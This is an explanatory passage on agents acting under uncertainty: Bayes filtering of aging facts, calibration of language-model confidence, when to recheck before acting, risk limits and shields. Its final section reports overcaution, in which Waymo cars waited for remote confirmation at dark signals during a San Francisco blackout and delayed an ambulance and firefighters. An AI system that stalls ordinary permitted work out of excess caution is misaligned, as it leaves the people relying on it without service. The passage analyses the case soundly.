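In the aisle example, θ is the pair of rates at which the aisle becomes blocked and clears. Suppose one fleet has seen 5 blockages in 500 seconds of watching clear aisles, and another has seen 500 in 50,000 seconds. Both estimate a blockage rate of 0.01 per second, so a single probability of a blockage would not show that the typical error in this estimate is about 45% for the first fleet and 4.5% for the second.

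Several learned predictors can reveal it. Developers train them from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, then compare their forecasts. If predictor i gives a blockage the probability pᵢ, and the average is p, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first part estimates chance, and the variance measures disagreement:

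| Four forecasts of a blockage | Average | Total | Chance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

More training data would probably help only in the second case. But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If none of the training data included a fallen pallet, all four predictors may confidently overlook one. With a language model, software can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Alves and Vermeersch point out that each repetition adds to the cost, and Bara's test showed that a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

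### Belief states and the Bayes filter

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent that has to act without seeing the true state of its world. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, define it with these parts:

| Part | Meaning | Aisle example |
|---|---|---|
| States s | What may be true | Clear, blocked |
| Actions a | What the agent can do | Wait, look, drive in, take a detour |
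| Observations o | What the agent may perceive | Alarm, no alarm |
| T(s′ \| s, a) | Chance that state s becomes s′ after action a | Chance that a clear aisle becomes blocked |
| Z(o \| s′, a) | Chance of observing o if the state is now s′ | Chance of an alarm if the aisle is blocked |
| R(s, a) | Gain or loss from action a in state s | Time lost behind a blockage |
| γ | How much less a later gain counts | |
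| Initial belief | Probability of each state at the start | Clear: 1, blocked: 0 |

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The belief state b(s) is the probability of each state given everything the agent has done and observed. The Bayes filter updates it in two steps.

Prediction: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Correction: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σₛ″ Z(o | s″, a) b̄(s″)

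The prediction step accounts for what may have changed since the last update by adding up the probabilities of every way the world could have reached each state. The correction step then multiplies each state's probability by how likely the new observation would be in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If no observation arrives, the agent runs only the prediction step, so old facts become less certain.

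If T and Z are correct, the belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for choosing its next action. The agent could delete its log of past observations and still act optimally, although finding the best action for a given belief is itself hard.

### How the aisle entry ages

In the warehouse example, a clear aisle becomes blocked at a rate of 0.01 per second, and a blocked one clears at 0.05 per second. Let p be the probability that the aisle is blocked. It rises as clear aisles become blocked and falls as blocked ones clear, so its rate of change is

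0.01(1 − p) − 0.05p = 0.01 − 0.06p

This is zero at p = 1/6, the share of time that such an aisle is blocked in the long run. If a robot has just seen the aisle clear, p starts at 0 and after t seconds reaches

p(t) = (1/6)(1 − e^(−0.06t))

Twenty seconds after the observation, the chance of a blockage is (1/6)(1 − e^(−1.2)), or 0.116. An entry that says "blocked" fades toward the same long-run value:

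| Age of the entry | Chance of a blockage after "clear" | Chance of a blockage after "blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 1 |
| 5 s | 0.043 | 0.784 |
| 10 s | 0.075 | 0.624 |
| 20 s | 0.116 | 0.418 |
| 60 s | 0.162 | 0.189 |
| 300 s | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The gap between the two columns halves about every 12 seconds. After a minute it hardly matters which entry the robot found.

Now suppose that a camera at the aisle raises an alarm 20 seconds after the "clear" entry. The camera detects 90% of blockages, but it also raises a false alarm in 10% of cases when the aisle is clear. The correction step gives

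(0.9 × 0.116) / (0.9 × 0.116 + 0.1 × 0.884) = 0.54

The result is well below 90% because clear aisles are much more common than blocked ones. Among 1,000 aisles in this situation, about 116 are blocked and cause 104 alarms, while the 884 clear ones cause 88 false alarms. If the camera had raised no alarm, the chance of a blockage would have dropped to 0.014.

Without the prediction step, the robot would still put the chance of a blockage at 0 after 20 seconds or an hour. The correction step would then multiply 0.9 by 0, so no number of alarms would raise the estimate. Starting from 0.01 would help only a little, because one alarm would raise the estimate to 0.08, compared with 0.55 for a filter with both steps. An old "blocked" entry would cause the opposite mistake. The estimated chance of a blockage would never fall over time, so robots would keep avoiding an aisle that had probably cleared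 long ago.

The calculation also depends on the rates being right. If clutter causes the blockages and takes ten times as long to clear, the true chance after 20 seconds is 0.173 instead of 0.116, a modest error. After five minutes, the true chance is 0.66, but the fleet calculates 0.167. Errors in the rates therefore matter most for old entries, because that is where the robot relies most on the rates.

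### The Belief-State Engine

A language-model agent usually has no explicit belief state, only the growing log in its context. Chattopadhayay and Halder object that two logs can support exactly the same belief and still lead the model to different actions, because the wording or the order differs. Their Belief-State Engine (BSE) keeps the probabilities outside the language model:

1. After each action, ordinary software updates the belief with the two steps of the Bayes filter.
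2. It writes a new prompt with a fixed description of the task and the current probability of each state.
3. The language model chooses an action from a list, without seeing the log.
4. If the answer is invalid, the software asks once more and then takes a default action.

If the software receives an observation that should be impossible in every state it considers likely, it flags the observation for a person, because its model of the environment is probably wrong.

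The researchers tested the BSE with GPT-4o on the Tiger problem, a classic puzzle in this field. A tiger sits behind one of two doors. Opening its door loses 100 points, opening the other earns 10, and listening loses 1. When the agent listens, the sound comes from the tiger's door 85% of the time. After one sound, the agent should assign a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being behind that door, and opening the other door would lose 6.5 points on average. A second sound from the same side raises the probability to 0.97, which makes opening the other door worthwhile.

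| What the language model sees | Right door | Average times it chose to listen | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the BSE | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.06 |
| The latest sound only | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |
| Its own notes in words | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |

The scores count later points slightly less. Both agents without the BSE opened a door after the first sound every time, so keeping notes in words made no difference. When given the probabilities, the model usually waited for more evidence.

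The size of the advantage is uncertain. In another 25 games with the same setup, the BSE agent found the right door in 21 (84%), barely better than the other two agents' 80%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might listen again without help. The paper's abstract lists six comparison methods, but the researchers ran only two. They left out conventional planning programs, which can solve a puzzle this small without a language model.

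Tiger also can't test the prediction step, because the tiger stays put while the agent listens. Removing that step made no clear difference, and the agent succeeded in 23 of 25 games. Without the correction step, the probabilities stayed at 50:50 and the agent succeeded in only one of 25 games, mostly listening until time ran out. An earlier version of the paper left out the prediction step by mistake, an error that results on Tiger would not have exposed.

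The BSE needs a known model of the environment, meaning the tables T and Z. The rules of Tiger specify both. A warehouse team could estimate them from its logs, but nobody has such tables for a customer's intentions or a large software project. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest treating uncertain rates as part of the hidden state, or learning the tables from data. They acknowledge that the mathematical guarantees fail if the model is wrong.

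The number of possible states is another limit, since thirty aisles that can each be clear or blocked have more than a billion combinations. A particle filter tracks only a few thousand possible states of the warehouse, advancing each one by the rules in T and giving more weight to those that fit the observations. Tracking each aisle separately is even simpler, but it ignores that one truck may block two aisles.

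Hiding the log from the language model also has a drawback, because the model then misses any report that doesn't fit the list of states. For example, if the list includes only "clear" and "blocked", the model never receives a worker's report of a wet floor in aisle 7.

### Agent-BRACE

For tasks where nobody can list all the states, an agent can attach its doubts to sentences. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, trained small language models to keep a list of short claims about a text game, each with one of seven labels:

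| Label | When the agent should use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | It has observed the fact this turn |
| Almost certain | It observed the fact earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since |
| Probable | It infers the fact from the goal or a strong pattern |
| Possible | It has not been there, but the context gives some reason to believe it |
| Unlikely | It has searched nearby and found no support |
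| Doubtful | Some evidence contradicts the claim |
| Unknown | It has no evidence |

The rule for "almost certain" has no equivalent of the prediction step. A fact drops from "confirmed" to "almost certain" after one turn and can then keep that label indefinitely. This suits the games, where doors and objects mostly stay as the player left them. In a shared warehouse, "aisle 7 is clear" would still be labeled "almost certain" an hour later unless somebody reported a blockage. A version for shared state would need labels that weaken over time, at different rates for different types of fact.

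Agent-BRACE uses two copies of the same language model. One updates the claims after each observation, and the other chooses an action based on the goal, the claims and the latest observation. Training rewarded both copies for winning. It also rewarded the claim-writing copy for making claims that matched the true state of the game, taking in new observations, and using a variety of labels. Rewarding variety seems risky, because an agent that has observed everything relevant should label every claim "confirmed".

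With Qwen2.5-3B, the method raised the average success rate over three types of game to 72.8%, from 58.3% when the same model was trained to act directly. With Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 74.0% to 79.3%, but on cooking games the model did worse than with direct training, at 69.0% against 75.5%. The range of labels also mattered. When Singh and colleagues allowed only "confirmed" and "unknown", the averages fell to 68.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 65.3% for Qwen3-4B.

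They measured the quality of the labels with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A claim stated at 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Lower is better, and always stating 0.5 gives 0.25. If a claim has a true probability q, the expected score is

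q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The best policy is therefore to state p = q, the honest probability. The remaining q(1 − q) comes from chance, and no choice of p can remove it.

To calculate the Brier score, Singh and colleagues converted the labels to numbers, from about 1 for "confirmed" to about 0 for "unknown". With Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 after 14 steps. The final score is higher, and so worse, than the 0.25 of random guessing, although Singh and colleagues describe it as far below that.

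Much of the problem probably comes from converting the labels to numbers. "Unknown" means that the agent has no evidence, not that the claim is false. Early in a game, 68% of "unknown" claims were true, falling to 54% later. Counting them as 0.5 would have improved the score without changing any labels. The strongest labels were much more reliable. According to the language model that checked them, at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones were true. Part of the improvement came from seeing more of the game, as the share of "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%.

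### How well language models judge their own certainty

If an agent writes "90% sure" in a shared record, other agents need to know how reliable that number is. Its reliability seems to depend a lot on the kind of question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

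Some later models are well calibrated when they label texts. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) grouped answers by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. On a typical task, the average gap was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. Agents that had to search a collection of documents did less well in Sánchez's audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). On questions designed to need five linked look-ups, with evidence buried among irrelevant documents, models from six companies were right 38% to 71% of the time. Sánchez describes their stated confidence as the same whether they were right or wrong.

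Models are much too optimistic about whether they will complete a long task. For example, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had stated 50% every time. The model had picked conjectures it thought it could solve, which favors those where it overestimated its chances, so the gap might be smaller on assigned work.

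Agents are also overconfident about ordinary computer tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before they started command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chance by 13 to 15 points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work, rather than asking whether it was right, gave the best-calibrated estimates.

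Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if an agent succeeds more often when it states higher confidence. ChatGPT solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A user with enough past cases could replace each stated probability with the success rate seen at that level. This doesn't work if the stated probabilities don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), a small study, tested six models on matching three short texts to their writers. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong.

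Good calibration alone is not enough. A fleet that gave every aisle a 1/6 chance of being blocked would be perfectly calibrated in the long run, but its robots could not tell a fresh "clear" entry from an old one. Alves and Vermeersch saw a similar effect in a small language model, whose stated confidence was off by only 0.07 on average but was almost useless for deciding which answers to accept. A simple classifier based on the model's internal activity was off by 0.22 but separated right from wrong answers far better.

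Models may hold better information about their accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it tested, but this signal was nearly unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the models' internal activity to align the two reduced the error in stated confidence. Training can also make stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for confidence that matched the final outcome of a task, and their confidence became a reliable early warning of failure.

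None of these studies tested whether a model can judge how likely an old entry is to still be true. For facts with a known rate of change, the Bayes filter gives a better estimate than the model does. For other facts, a team can test the model's stated probabilities on its own records. If 100 entries marked 0.9 are well calibrated, about 84 to 96 of them should turn out to be true. The team should pick the entries at random rather than use ones that agents have already rechecked. Agents tend to recheck entries they rate as less certain, so that sample would leave out the confident mistakes.

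## Planning with uncertain and delayed information

Even with a well-calibrated probability, a robot deciding whether to drive into aisle 7 must also consider how bad a mistake would be and whether it can check first.

### The aisle decision

Suppose that driving into a blocked aisle costs 100, in whatever unit the fleet uses for lost time and damage, while a detour costs 10 and driving through a clear aisle costs nothing. For a cost of 1, the robot can also look down the aisle first, see for certain whether it is clear, and take the detour if it isn't. If p is the chance of a blockage, the average costs are

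entering: 100p  detour: 10  looking first: 1 + 10p

For a "clear" entry that is 20 seconds old, the Bayes filter gives a probability of p = 0.116 that the entry is wrong. Driving straight in then has an expected loss of 11.6, compared with 10 for the detour and 2.2 for looking first. Driving straight in is therefore the worst of the three options, even though the entry has an 88% probability of being right.

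A robot that can't look should enter as long as 100p is less than 10, so p must be below 0.1. Since p(t) = (1/6)(1 − e^(−0.06t)), it reaches 0.1 when

e^(−0.06t) = 0.4, which gives t = ln(2.5)/0.06 = 15.3 seconds

If the robot can look, entering has to cost less than 1 + 10p instead, so p must be below 1/90. It reaches that value when

e^(−0.06t) = 1 − 6/90 = 0.933, which gives t = 1.15 seconds

The same entry is therefore good enough to act on for about 15 seconds or for about one, depending on whether a look is available. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, a system that decides when an agent should recheck its stored facts, give a general formula. For a fact that was certain when observed, it becomes

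age limit = ln[p∞ / (p∞ − p*)] / κ

Here κ is the sum of the two rates of change (0.06 per second), p∞ is the long-run chance that the fact is false (1/6), and p* is the chance at which the agent should choose differently. If p* is above p∞, the entry never expires. This happens in the first row of the table, which shows how the limits for aisle 7 vary with the stakes:

| Cost of entering a blocked aisle | Age limit without a look | Age limit with a look |
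|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 2.7 s |
| 100 | 15.3 s | 1.15 s |
| 1,000 | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |

If the aisle changed ten times more slowly, every limit would be ten times longer. An expiry time should therefore depend on the stakes and the rate of change. Cheng and colleagues gave their human judges a similar rule for the rate of change. An assistant may need to fetch a stock price again within seconds or minutes, but it can use the same list of United Nations members for a year.

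### What a check is worth

A check is useful only if it can change the decision. Without a look, the robot pays the smaller of 100p and 10. With a perfect look, it takes the detour only when the aisle is blocked and pays 10p on average, so the value of looking is

min(100p, 10) − 10p

After 20 seconds this is 8.8, the most the robot should give up for a look. The value peaks at 9 when p is 0.1 and falls to zero as the robot becomes certain that the aisle is clear or blocked. The same formula applies to a "blocked" report. For the first 2.1 seconds after such a report, p is above 0.9 and the robot should take the detour without looking. After that, the chance that the aisle has cleared is high enough to make a look worthwhile.

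An imperfect check is worth less than a perfect one, and sometimes it is worth nothing. The aisle camera, for example, is right 90% of the time. In the first 1.3 seconds after a "clear" report, the chance of a blockage would be below 10% even if the camera then showed one. A robot choosing between entering the aisle and taking the detour should therefore enter regardless of what the camera shows, so the reading has no value.

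Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply this reasoning to facts that an agent remembers about a user. In their example, an agent has a 60-day-old shipping address with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It can send routine documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They also prove that if checks can be wrong, the agent should decline without checking when the stakes are high enough. Suppose the address really is 72% likely to be right, and a check gives the right answer 90% of the time. A confirmed address still has a 4% chance of being wrong. If a misdirected parcel costs more than about 24 times as much as not sending it, even a confirmed address isn't safe enough, so there is no point in checking.

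Their program, AMV-Guard, estimates these quantities before each action that changes something. On 640 simulated tasks, it approved no harmful actions and spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs. A policy of checking everything cost more and still approved harmful actions in 23.7% of cases, probably because some facts in the test could not be checked and some checks gave wrong answers. However, AMV-Guard let only 44% of proposed actions go ahead, and a broader measure of harm in the same test was still 7%.

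Without explicit probability estimates, language models often judge poorly whether to check something before acting. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a game in which one of several boxes contains a prize. Each check of a box multiplies the final reward by a factor γ, so the best policy is to keep checking until one box has a probability above γ. If each check reduces the reward by 10%, the agent should choose a box once it is 90% sure. Even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow this policy when the prompt included the probabilities. On more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether to look up an answer, agents chose poorly until they received explicit estimates. The models' own confidence had to be corrected before it could supply those estimates. On one set of factual questions, correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage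 points to 3.

Repeated checks bring less and less. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, consider an agent that chooses between a known reward and an unknown one, which it can observe only with random errors of typical size σ. After j observations, one more can raise the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

The second observation can therefore add at most 0.28σ, and the eleventh at most 0.04σ. Waiting is worthwhile mainly when the options are hard to tell apart and delay does little harm. The formula assumes that the unknown reward stays the same. In an aisle that keeps changing, early observations also become less useful, so there is even less reason to collect many before acting.

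An agent can also check too early. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent that looks immediately after clicking "submit" may see only a loading page, while one that waits a fixed time may sit idle after the page has loaded. The paper adds idle time to a penalty for each step lost because the agent looked too early or because its action, though valid on the screen it saw, was no longer valid when it took effect. A separate program watches the screen continuously and decides when the agent should look.

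### Limits on risk

Average cost is a poor guide when some outcomes are unacceptable however rare they are. Planners can use other criteria, and these may favor different actions. For the 20-second-old "clear" entry, the costs are:

| Choice | Average | Chance of driving into a blockage | Average of the worst fifth of cases | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 11.6 | 11.6% | 58.2 | 100 |
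| Detour | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Look first | 2.2 | 0 | 6.8 | 11 |

A chance constraint sets a maximum probability of harm, and the planner picks the most efficient action that stays below it. With a maximum of 5%, the robot could drive in without looking until the entry was 5.9 seconds old. Chance constraints suit frequent actions with reliable probabilities and failures of similar severity, such as delays from ordinary aisle traffic. But they don't account for severity, so a 1% chance of a scratch counts the same as a 1% chance of an injury.

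Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst fifth in the table. It is more suitable than a chance constraint when failures differ a lot in size. Suppose two actions each fail 1% of the time, one with a loss of 100 and the other with a loss of 10,000. Both pass the same chance constraint, but the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 20 for the first and 2,000 for the second. However, the planner needs good estimates of rare, large losses, for which it usually has the least data.

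Worst-case planning ignores probabilities and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, that action is the detour, because looking is worse (11) if the aisle is blocked. A worst-case planner would therefore take the detour without ever looking, even one second after a "clear" report, as long as "blocked" stayed on its list of possible states. This approach suits decisions that risk irreversible harm, provided the list is complete and a tolerable safe option exists.

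A limit on each action also doesn't limit the total. If an agent takes 100 independent actions, each with a 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

To keep the total risk of a 100-action plan at or below 1%, the designer can allow each action a 0.01% risk. This works whether or not the failures are independent, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual chances. Independence does affect how many actions are likely to fail together. If each action instead had a 1% risk and all 100 relied on the same map entry, the chance of any failure might be only 1%, but all 100 would fail together.

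### Safety margins from past errors

When reliable probabilities aren't available, conformal prediction can also turn a robot's past prediction errors into a safety margin. Suppose a robot predicts where a forklift will be in five seconds, and the fleet has recorded the errors of 99 earlier predictions. For a margin that includes the forklift's true position 90% of the time, the robot takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3.6 meters, the robot stays at least 3.6 meters from the predicted position.

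This works because, if nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The robot needs no model of how forklifts move, and a poor prediction method still works but produces a wide margin.

The guarantee weakens when conditions have changed since the fleet collected the errors. Suppose the old errors were spread evenly between 0 and 4 meters, so a margin of 3.6 meters covered 90% of them. If drivers on the night shift go faster and the errors are now spread evenly between 0 and 6 meters, the same margin covers only 60%. A margin calibrated on fresh positions is also too small when the position is ten seconds old. The fleet should therefore use recent cases and calibrate separately for different position ages. This leaves fewer cases for calibrating each margin, which makes the margins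 less certain.

Even if conditions don't change, the 90% coverage is an average over all cases. Coverage might be 97% in straight aisles and 70% at junctions. The 90% also applies to only one prediction at a time. If the errors were independent, ten predictions in a row would all be covered only about 35% of the time. A planner can avoid this by calibrating on the largest error in each past ten-step route, so that one margin covers all ten predictions on 90% of routes.

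### Adding recent actions to the state

A delay is easier to handle if its length is known. Suppose a planner receives a robot's position two seconds late. The latest message gives the position as 10 meters, and the robot has been driving forward at 1 meter per second, as commanded, since that measurement. The planner can estimate that the robot is now at about 12 meters. If it used the reported position instead, it would brake two meters too late.

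To plan correctly, the agent uses the last state it observed and every action it has taken since in place of the current state. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, show that this combination contains everything the agent needs to choose its next action, if observations reveal the full state and the rules for how the state changes are known. From it, the agent can calculate the probability of each possible current state by running the prediction step once for each of those actions.

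The cost is a much larger planning problem. With S possible states, A actions and a delay of d steps, there are S × A^d combinations. For a robot with 1,000 possible positions and five actions, this means:

| Delay | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 1 step | 5,000 |
| 3 steps | 125,000 |
| 10 steps | about 9.8 billion |

Ryabchenko and Mou reduce this for agents that see the state only occasionally. In their model, each action has its own chance of revealing the state, and some actions may serve only to reveal it. The agent learns nothing new between observations, so after each observation it can choose a sequence of actions and follow it until the next. This approach doesn't carry over to a constant delay, where an old observation arrives at every step and may require a change of plan.

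The planner's own actions are also only one source of change. If another robot moved during those two seconds, the planner has to allow for every move the robot could have made.

### Shields that allow for delay

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks any that could break a safety rule. Ordinary shields are designed for cases where the current state is known. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends them to delayed observations. The extended shield computes every state the world may now be in and blocks any action that would be unsafe in at least one of them. Cano Córdoba tests it in a grid world and in Carla, a driving simulator.

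For example, suppose a robot is in cell 3 of an aisle, facing a forklift that can move one cell per step in either direction. If the shield's latest observation, from one step ago, puts the forklift in cell 6, the forklift is now somewhere in cells 5 to 7 and could be anywhere in cells 4 to 8 after the next step. The shield must stop the robot from driving into cell 4 but can let it wait. If the observation is two steps old, the forklift could reach cell 3 on the next step, so waiting is also unsafe and the robot has to back up.

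The shield also has to account for later moves, because a move that is safe now can lead to a situation where every later move is unsafe. Designers therefore treat the problem as a game against an opponent who can make any permitted move, and allow only actions after which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the opponent does. As the delay grows, fewer actions meet this test, and eventually there may be none. The guarantee covers only the moves on the list, so if the forklift can drop its load, the list has to include that.

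### How far language models commit to unseen facts

When language models plan with missing information, they can fill the gaps with assumptions or plan only as far as they have seen. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compared these strategies. In the main test, a model had to reach a coin in a nine-room building. It knew which room held the coin but not which rooms were connected. Cautious agents used only the connections they had observed, planned a route to an unexplored room, and continued from there. Bold agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned when a move failed. Some bold agents also received accurate statistics, such as that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of the buildings.

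The table shows averages over 100 buildings for agents that wrote the plans themselves:

| Model | Strategy | Solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | Cautious | 100% | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| | Bold | 99% | 3.10 | 4.09 |
| | Bold, with statistics | 100% | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Cautious | 100% | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| | Bold | 99% | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| | Bold, with statistics | 100% | 1.51 | 2.51 |
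| Qwen3.8-27B | Cautious | 100% | 0.00 | 4.45 |
| | Bold | 100% | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| | Bold, with statistics | 100% | 1.62 | 2.62 |

Without statistics, guessing saved less than one model call per building and caused about three failures. Statistics raised the savings to nearly two calls and reduced the failures to about one and a half. Guessing with good statistics was therefore worthwhile only if a failed move was less harmful than making about 1.1 to 1.4 extra model calls. In the simulator, a failed move left the agent where it was, but a failure involving a real robot or a payment could do far more harm.

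The pattern was similar in a household test with hidden rooms and objects, where models could rely on common sense. Qwen averaged 2.67 failures and 3.67 calls per task when guessing, compared with 0.14 failures and 5.89 calls when cautious. Agents that guessed at first and became cautious after a few failures usually fell in between.

Other agents wrote a formal description of the building and left the planning to conventional software. They tended to write likely connections into the description as if they were facts. When given statistics, Gemini sometimes restored a likely connection after observing that it didn't exist. Caution didn't prevent errors from outdated information either. DeepSeek's cautious version averaged 1.59 failed attempts per building, 1.52 of them because the description still placed the agent in a room it had left.

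The cautious agents never received the statistics, so the study didn't test the best strategy in the aisle example, which is to use probabilities to decide where to look and move only after looking. *StochSIPP* (Kemisetti, Shperberg and Sung, 2027) presents a conventional planner that does this. On 50 simulated warehouse maps, a short route led through a gate that was open half the time, and a long route was always safe. Before the robot set out, StochSIPP planned a response to each possible reading of the gate. It reached the goal in every trial, with an average arrival time of 11.6. Planners that always took the long route also reached the goal every time, but their average arrival time was 14.1. Planners that risked the gate route succeeded in only 49.7% of trials.

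This comparison favors StochSIPP because the other planners had to commit to a route before seeing the gate. It also assumes that sensors are never wrong and that a gate stays as it was when the robot saw it, so observations never become stale. Planning for every combination of readings also slows down quickly as the number of uncertain readings grows. It took 0.002 seconds with two uncertain readings at once and 40 seconds with six, and larger cases did not finish in the time allowed.

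### Agents that plan on different beliefs

Agents can each plan well for what they believe and still get in each other's way. Suppose a fleet has agreed on two plans. If aisle 7 is clear, robot 1 takes aisle 7 and robot 2 takes aisle 8. If it is blocked, robot 1 takes aisle 8 and robot 2 takes aisle 9. A report that a pallet is blocking aisle 7 reaches robot 1 but not robot 2, so both drive into aisle 8. Either plan would have worked if both robots had followed it. Even the plan based on the outdated map would have worked, because robot 1 could have turned around at the pallet.

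Robot 1 already knew the truth about aisle 7, so better probabilities about it would not have helped. It needed to know what robot 2 believed. Until it does, neither aisle 8 nor aisle 9 is safe, because robot 2 may be in either. A confirmation from robot 2 would tell robot 1 what it needs to know, but robot 2 can't be sure that the confirmation arrived. A practical solution is to keep the old aisle assignments in force until the fleet manager has heard from both robots. Robot 1 then waits outside aisle 7, which delays it but doesn't cause a collision.

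Planning for such situations in advance is much harder than planning for one agent. Suppose a robot chooses among three actions at each of three steps and gets one of two possible readings after each of the first two. It can face seven situations, so it has 3^7 = 2,187 possible plans. Two such robots have almost 4.8 million pairs of plans. The planner can't optimize the robots separately, because the best plan for each depends on the other's plan.

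### When caution does harm

A strict risk limit may leave an agent with no permitted action. Kemisetti and colleagues also tested maps where every route led through an uncertain gate. The planners that required a safety probability of at least 70% returned no plan, while StochSIPP checked the gates one by one and always arrived. A system with a risk limit therefore needs a fallback action, and designers have to assess the risk of that action too.

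Agents can also spend most of their time rechecking facts. Wu and colleagues gave a Qwen3-8B agent 26 facts about a simulated world and let the world change for 2,000 steps. Without any rechecking, the agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a fact that was still true, but on only 6.3% of those that relied on a fact that had changed. Rechecking was necessary, but an agent that rechecked eagerly and without limit spent 70.7% of its steps on it. The ERRAND method rechecks a fact only if the expected benefit exceeds the value of the step it would use, and it also uses anything the agent happens to observe along the way. With no limit on rechecking, ERRAND spent 11.0% of its steps on it. Even with a limit, it finished 4.5 percentage points ahead of the unlimited eager agent. The scripted world suits ERRAND's formulas because facts switch back and forth between two values, so the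 advantage could be smaller elsewhere.

Robots usually stop when they are uncertain, but stopping isn't always safe. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. The company had introduced these confirmations early on "out of an abundance of caution". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose sharply, and delayed answers added to the congestion.

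Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator more detail. A car that requests confirmation is designed to wait until a remote worker answers. Requests rose far above the usual number at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended rides at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops happened away from dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation rule.

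The stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, The Voice of San Francisco reported. A city employee who called the company's emergency line had spent 53 minutes on hold.

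This is a fairly clear case of caution causing harm, and the company's own account supports this. But it doesn't show that the cars should never have asked for confirmation, because nobody knows how many collisions this prevented. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw the problem as an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

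The aisle example helps explain what went wrong. A look is worth up to 8.8 to a robot with a 20-second-old entry, so the robot should look when the penalty for looking is only 1. If every robot has to ask the same few people, the wait may raise that penalty above 8.8, and the robot should then take the detour. A rule that makes sense for one car can therefore fail for hundreds that become uncertain at the same moment. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, and clearing them may be difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

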